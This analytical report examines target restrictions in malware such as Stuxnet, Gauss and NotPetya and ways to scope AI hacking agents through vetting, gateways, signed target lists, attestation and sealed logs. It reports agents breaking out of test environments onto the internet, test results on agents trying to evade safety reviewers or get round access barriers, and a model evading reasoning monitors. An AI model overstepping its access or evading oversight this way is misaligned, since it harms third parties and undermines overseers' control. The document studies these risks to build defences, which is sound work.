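Gauss tried to derive the key to its encrypted payload from the configuration of each computer it reached. Only the intended machine would produce the right key, so the payload would stay encrypted everywhere else. Someone who captured Stuxnet could remove its target check and reuse the rest, but someone who captured Gauss could not read the payload without the key. According to Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, Kaspersky's analysts tried millions of combinations without success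 and then asked the public for help.

The encryption also prevented outsiders from auditing the target restriction, because they could not read the payload to learn what it was meant to do. In Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption*, a Kaspersky researcher said that even breaking the encryption would probably not reveal which configuration the attackers were looking for. The encryption also covered only part of Gauss. Securelist reports that the files Gauss placed on USB sticks collected information about the computers they reached, whether or not the payload decrypted.

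A lock like this also does little to limit targets if many computers have the configuration that opens it. Arctic Wolf's *GPUGate Malware* describes malware from 2025 whose payload stays encrypted on computers without a graphics processor. That condition excludes some machines but leaves a vast number of possible victims.

### Why NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya destroyed data on computers around the world. It looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, but its damage was irreversible. The British and American governments blamed the Russian military (Axios, *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation*, 2018). Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian computers had been infected too (Meyer, *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'*, 2018).

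The attackers had taken over the update system of M.E.Doc, Ukraine's most popular accounting software, so its users installed the malware through what looked like an ordinary update. This limited where NotPetya started, because the first victims would be organisations that paid taxes or did business in Ukraine, but it did not limit where the malware spread from there.

Multinational companies also used M.E.Doc, and their Ukrainian offices shared networks with offices elsewhere. NotPetya spread through those networks automatically, using stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows. As Kaminska and colleagues emphasise, it had no check to distinguish between targets before it did damage. The attackers could have identified their victims unusually well, because the malicious M.E.Doc updates also collected each organisation's official Ukrainian registration number. That number identifies an owner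 much more directly than anything Stuxnet checked, but NotPetya did not use it to decide which computers to destroy.

The shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million, along with 49,000 laptops and 3,500 servers. Merck, a drug company, had to stop production and borrow vaccines from an American emergency stockpile, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review*. The same article cites $1.2 billion in losses reported by companies by late 2017. The *NotPetya/ExPetr Cyberattack Case Study*, a teaching document, gives the commonly cited total of about $10 billion, which is a rough estimate because many victims never published their losses.

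Sources also disagree about where the damage fell. Axios cites the security firm ESET's estimate that 80 per cent of it was in Ukraine, whereas Kaminska and colleagues write that most was outside. ESET may have been counting computers rather than financial losses. Either way, the malware started in Ukraine and spread beyond it. The attackers may not have cared where it spread, and the British government condemned NotPetya's "indiscriminate design".

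Kaminska and colleagues propose a norm that states should design cyber operations to avoid indiscriminate damage and review each one before launching it. Negligence would count as a breach. Outsiders could judge compliance by examining the malware afterwards, as researchers did with Stuxnet and NotPetya. An AI developer could put a similar rule in a contract. Some of the evidence would be on victims' computers, beyond the customer's control.

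The proposed norm concerns precision, though, and deliberately avoids sorting targets into lawful and unlawful ones, so malware that disabled one particular hospital and nothing else would satisfy it. Encryption like Gauss's could also prevent outsiders from examining the code.

### Limiting a tool and limiting its maker

Every copy of Stuxnet carried its restriction, even though copying usually makes software harder to restrict. Richard Clarke, a former American counterterrorism chief, thought the code looked as though "a team of Washington lawyers" had written or governed it. The attackers had chosen the restriction themselves, and no supplier had imposed it on them. They had their own reasons for restraint, since damage in other countries could have exposed the operation. But they could have removed the restriction from the next version, and they had already loosened their limits on how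 Stuxnet spread when the old ones became inconvenient.

The check also did not restrict anyone else who used the same methods. Symantec's timeline shows that other malware was using one of Stuxnet's Windows flaws in 2008, and according to Securelist, Gauss later targeted the same flaw with an exploit that Stuxnet had introduced. Langner warned that the attack on Natanz was highly specific but relied on generic tactics that others could use against different plants.

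An AI model can write many tools, and a check inside one doesn't restrict the next. The developer has to make the model add a check to every tool. If the model left the check out of one tool in a hundred, about ten of its first thousand tools would be unrestricted.

### Requiring a model to write the check

A developer could train its model to put a target check in any destructive code it writes, and to refuse if the operator won't describe the target precisely enough. If the developer also ran the model, it could use a classifier to inspect the finished code for that check.

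This would be useful protection against another NotPetya. It would also make the operator commit to a technical description of the target, which would go into any audit log. Many military customers might accept this, because they don't want their malware destroying an ally's computers. But the Pentagon's cyber manual states a preference for tools that depend on as few specific conditions as possible, so some units would resist a check that made each tool useless against the next target.

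The requirement would give much less protection against a customer that deliberately broke the restriction. Once the customer has the code, it can delete the check by hand or use another company's model to do it. Encrypting the payload as Gauss did would not prevent this, because the customer supplied the target's configuration and could derive the key from it. A developer could try to hand over only finished programs that the customer couldn't alter, but few armed forces would use a weapon they could not inspect.

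The model would also have to rely on the operator's description of the target. If the operator gave it a clinic's configuration and said it was an army depot's, the check would work as designed and the malware would damage only the clinic.

Hospitals could help by marking their computers with a digital version of the red cross, and malware would have to check for this mark before acting. But an army could put the same mark on its own machines, and the malware might have to enter a hospital's network to read the mark. The check would also be as easy to delete from the malware as any other.

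Finally, many operations, including most stages of the depot example, use no destructive program that could contain a check. When an AI agent works through a system's own commands, any technical limit has to apply to the agent's access, not to code it leaves behind.

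## Restricted access and scoped tools for AI agents

AI companies already limit what agents can reach when they sell hacking capabilities to commercial security teams. These teams look for weaknesses in systems with the owners' permission, so an AI company can ask who gave it. An intelligence agency could use much of the same software, but it rarely has its target's permission.

### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

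Anthropic first chose the customers itself, through Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reports that the company did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally but hoped to offer similar models widely once it had new safeguards.

By October, Anthropic was offering newer Mythos models to customers, including individuals, who passed its checks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds exploit development and penetration testing. Only organisations can apply for this tier, and each can give it to at most 75 people. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

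The identity checks are fairly thorough. Individuals must show government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations must provide their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants also describe their security work, and those seeking Red Team Access must provide evidence of it, such as a professional accreditation or a redacted report from an earlier test.

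Anthropic does less to check who owns the systems being tested. In-house and government red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but they don't have to give Anthropic a list of the systems. Testing firms qualify mainly through their credentials and need separate approval to work for clients. Anthropic's usage policy still applies, including its ban on testing systems without the owner's permission.

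Anthropic normally retains customers' data to look for misuse, and by default people review the automated safety flags. It can narrow or withdraw a customer's access if it sees a violation. But organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can use the models for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data. Anthropic is also preparing a service that will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

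### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). For defensive work, its Blue tier removes some filters around general-purpose models. Its Red tier provides models trained specifically to find and exploit vulnerabilities.

In November, OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's early results included at least 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and exploits for 948 in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's owners, who patched them.

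OpenAI verifies Daybreak customers' identities, monitors their use and requires legal attestations about it. It added stricter account security for GPT-6 Cyber and more monitoring for rule-breaking by the model itself. The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a user asks for something high-risk. OpenAI advertises "scope controls" too, but its published advice leaves customers to specify which systems the agent may target. Like Anthropic, OpenAI seems to know much more about its customers than about the systems they test.

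Monitoring has already caused friction with these customers. In late October OpenAI told Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing it. Some feared OpenAI would train competing products on their work. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent misuse. An intelligence agency would have more reason to object to monitoring because it has far more to hide than these users do.

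In a published test of how much help the Red tier unlocks, OpenAI gave models requests for advanced hacking work, such as bypassing authentication or developing a chain of exploits, and counted how many they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5 per cent with its usual safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, then the newest Red model, completed 95.0 per cent, up from 57.3 per cent for its predecessor.

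Removing the outside filters barely changed Sol's result, so the model's own refusals were blocking nearly all of these requests. OpenAI trained most of those refusals out of the Red model, so the company must rely on vetting and monitoring its customers. The test counted completed requests and did not measure whether a model could tell an authorised tester from a criminal.

### Agents that left their test environments

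Vetting a customer does not guarantee that the agent will do only what the customer wants. The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face in July had no instructions to attack it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) links the incident to difficult problems in ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which models try to turn known flaws into working exploits.

Other developers have had similar incidents. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) describes agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others hacking their way onto the open internet within a few months. By early October, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) called such cases "seemingly routine" and cited a Reuters report that OpenAI models had accessed Australian government systems.

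An agent can reach external systems without copying the model that controls it. Matt Tait, a former security specialist at GCHQ, said there was "zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could extract themselves and run elsewhere, because they need machines that are effectively supercomputers. If he is right, the model's operator can still stop the agent, provided someone notices what it is doing.

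Legal responsibility is less clear. American prosecutors generally have to show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at the developers had told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not bring charges for these incidents under the current hacking law. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, thought developers could no longer claim ignorance after several incidents. At a Senate hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm said that if the reports on OpenAI's incidents had described an employee instead of an agent, they would read like a confession.

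A target restriction could lead to the same dispute. If an agent working on the Russian depot strayed into the hospital's network, the agency could say it had not ordered the intrusion and blame the developer's model. It could also use that excuse for an intrusion it had ordered. A contract could make the customer responsible for everything the agent does, but the customer could fairly reply that the developer trained the agent.

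### Testing whether agents stay within bounds

OpenAI has since tried to make its models respect limits more reliably. Eric Wallace, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the model was trained to stay "within the scope that researchers set".

OpenAI published detailed results for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran the tests below at maximum reasoning effort, without the safeguards that would normally surround the models.

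| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has just blocked an action as unsafe | Trying a similar action or evading the reviewer | 5% | None |
| The agent has just met a barrier, such as an "access denied" message, during office work | Looking for a way around the barrier | 64% | 19% |
| The agent faces an extremely hard hacking exercise, with a tempting target planted in the surrounding test system | Mounting a substantial attack on the planted target | 55.4% | None |

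OpenAI wrote the first two tests after finishing Astra's training. It designed the third after the Hugging Face incident and built no training exercises to match it, although Astra's training did penalise cheating more generally. Astra left the planted targets alone even though it nearly always failed the assigned task, solving only 1.3 per cent of the hacking exercises legitimately.

OpenAI warns that a result of zero does not prove Astra will stay within every limit in real use. The hacking test had only two planted targets, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Astra is also better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and it could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to.

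Astra's 19 per cent is the most worrying figure for a target restriction. Those tasks were mostly low-stakes office work, but an agent that tried to reach a target outside its approved list would meet a similar barrier. If the agent might look for a way around it, the barrier has to work without the agent's cooperation.

Some security experts think ordinary controls can manage much of this risk. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US government's cybersecurity agency, told Johnson that companies can monitor agents and limit their permissions. He accepted that this would reduce capability and speed somewhat.

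### A penetration test with scoped tools

Suppose a supermarket chain hires a testing firm to find out whether an intruder could get from its website to its payroll system. The firm gives much of the work to an AI agent, and the two companies agree on tools that limit what the agent can reach.

The supermarket starts by listing the systems the agent may test, the dates of the test and any forbidden actions, such as changing someone's pay. Its head of security signs the list digitally. Software can use the signature to check who approved the list and whether anyone has changed it since. If the testing firm wants to add a system, it has to ask the supermarket for a new signature.

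The agent runs on a machine that can reach other systems only through a gateway, a separate program that the agent cannot change. When the agent tries to connect to a server, the gateway blocks the connection unless the server is on the signed list, so the agent doesn't have to judge whose server it is.

The list has to be checked carefully, because one internet address can serve several companies and cloud providers sometimes reassign addresses. The gateway also can't monitor everything that happens beyond the first machine, so the supermarket has to use its own network controls to stop the agent moving from an approved system to an unapproved one.

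To use the gateway, the agent needs a credential, a digital pass that might expire after an hour. The system issues a new one only if the test is still authorised. A stolen pass therefore soon stops working, and an agent that someone forgot to switch off loses access after the authorisation ends. Anthropic has a looser rule for Defense Access, whose customers must replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, the company will stop accepting long-lived keys for that tier.

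The gateway records every connection attempted through it in a tamper-evident log. Each entry includes a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. The firm could recalculate all the later fingerprints to hide a change, but it sends the latest fingerprint to the supermarket every few minutes, and the supermarket can later compare those fingerprints with the log. This would expose altered records but not a connection that bypassed the gateway.

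A second party has to approve the riskiest steps. For example, before the agent uses an exploit against the payroll system, someone at the supermarket checks that a failure won't delay wages. OpenAI offers a faster review, in which a second model examines certain actions before the agent carries them out.

Even an instruction to ask for approval can help. In one set of OpenAI's tests, models did office tasks designed to invite mistakes, such as unauthorised purchases. Telling one model, Sol, when it needed the user's approval cut its rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent. The rate for another model, Astra, fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent, so the instruction could not replace a gateway.

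On the third day the agent finds a password that might work at the company that processes the supermarket's card payments. That company isn't on the list, so the gateway blocks the connection and logs the attempt. The testing firm tells the supermarket, which asks the payment company for permission. If the payment company agrees, both companies sign a new list. If it refuses, the testers report the exposed password without trying it.

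The arrangement works well because the systems' owners take part. They know what belongs to them, can refuse permission, and can check the testing firm's records against their own.

### The same tools at an intelligence agency

Anthropic's programme accepts government red teams, but the cyber unit, as a customer, would need separate terms to break into the depot's systems and read its shipping records. The unit would also keep its target list secret and run the gateway on its own classified network.

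| Part | What it still does for the agency | What an outsider loses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed target list | It stops an agent or junior operator from adding a target. | The agency signs the list, and the developer can't read it. |
| Gateway | It blocks direct connections to systems that aren't on the list. | The agency can change the gateway or use another one. |
| Short-lived credentials | They limit the damage from stolen or forgotten access. | The developer can refuse to renew them only if it issues them. |
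| Tamper-evident log | It gives the agency's own inspectors a reliable record. | The developer has no access to the record or its fingerprints. |
| Second approval | Another official has to consider the operation. | Both officials work for the customer. |

These tools would still prevent many mistakes. An agency has good reason to keep its agent out of a Portuguese clinic, since an accidental intrusion could expose the operation and anger an ally. After the incidents of 2026, an agency might want such controls even if no developer required them.

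These controls offer much less protection when the agency deliberately chooses a forbidden target. An official can add a clinic to the list of approved targets, and the gateway will then let the agent reach it. A second official reviewing the operation may consider it lawful and approve it, even if it breaks the agency's promise to the developer.

Short-lived credentials give the developer more power if it also runs the model. The unit would have to request a new credential every hour or day, and the developer could refuse. But the developer would need some evidence of a breach to justify refusing, and the agency would hold most of that evidence.

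A unit can use a label such as "Host 14" to hide a target's address from the classifiers that OpenAI runs for the Pentagon, but the gateway needs the real address to make the connection. The gateway's log would therefore be much better evidence of which networks the agent contacted directly.

A developer could use the gateway to enforce a narrow exclusion without learning the agency's targets. The developer would sign a list of addresses belonging to hospitals and civilian electricity suppliers, and the gateway would block any destination on that list, even if the agency had approved it. The agency would not have to ask the developer about individual operations, so it should find this easier to accept than giving the developer an approval role. The list would not protect a hospital whose address nobody had recorded, or one that lost service when the unit disabled its internet provider.

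The larger problem is that the agency could delete the developer's list from a gateway it runs itself. The developer would need some way to check that the list was still there.

### Checking use without seeing it

Hardware attestation could provide part of that check. A security chip calculates a fingerprint of the software on a machine and signs it with a key the chip protects. The developer could compare this fingerprint with that of the approved version of the gateway. It would learn that the exclusion list was in place without seeing any connections.

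The developer could go further and encrypt the model so that only a machine with the approved gateway could get the key to run it. Deleting the list would then stop the model from starting. This would be an unusually strong limit for a customer-run deployment, because it would work without the developer observing any use or waiting for a complaint.

Cloud companies already offer machines that support attestation. It is less reliable against a determined owner with physical access to the machine, and researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in the chips it depends on. Using it to enforce target restrictions on an intelligence agency still appears to be only a proposal. The agency would have to let signed statements leave a classified network and give the developer a say in software updates. Attestation also covers only the machines that have it, so the agency could write an exploit on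 one of them and use it from a machine without attestation.

Sealed logs would help an outsider investigate after an incident. The agency would keep its gateway log, encrypted, and regularly send fingerprints of the entries to an outside body. Properly designed fingerprints would not reveal the targets, although their timing might show when the agency was busy. If a hospital lost service and complained, an inspector could search the log for the hospital's addresses and use the fingerprints to check whether the agency had altered the entries after the complaint.

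The cryptography is mature, and web browsers already rely on similarly protected public logs to help expose wrongly issued website certificates. But no intelligence agency is publicly known to seal its operational logs for a software supplier in this way. Sealed logs would also do little about quiet spying, because a hospital may never notice it.

A third-party auditor with a security clearance could look for breaches without waiting for a complaint. The auditor would read the target list and the log at the agency, then tell the developer only whether the agency had complied. Software can match an address, but the auditor could also investigate whether a server belonged to a hospital, or whether the agent had reached it by accident.

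Inspectors have had access to secrets before. Italy's parliamentary committee, for example, used the customer's own logs when it investigated Graphite. But having an auditor apply a private developer's rule instead of the law is untested, and none of the published AI contract terms provides for an auditor of cyber targets. Independent review is scarce even for the developers' own work, and the experts who spoke to Johnson after the summer's incidents criticised the lack of it.

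The agency and the developer would have to agree on who appoints the auditor, and the auditor would need access to more than the gateway. She could compare the log with the agency's mission orders to look for operations that should have used the model but left no record. A missing record might mean that the unit had used a second gateway or had moved an exploit elsewhere.
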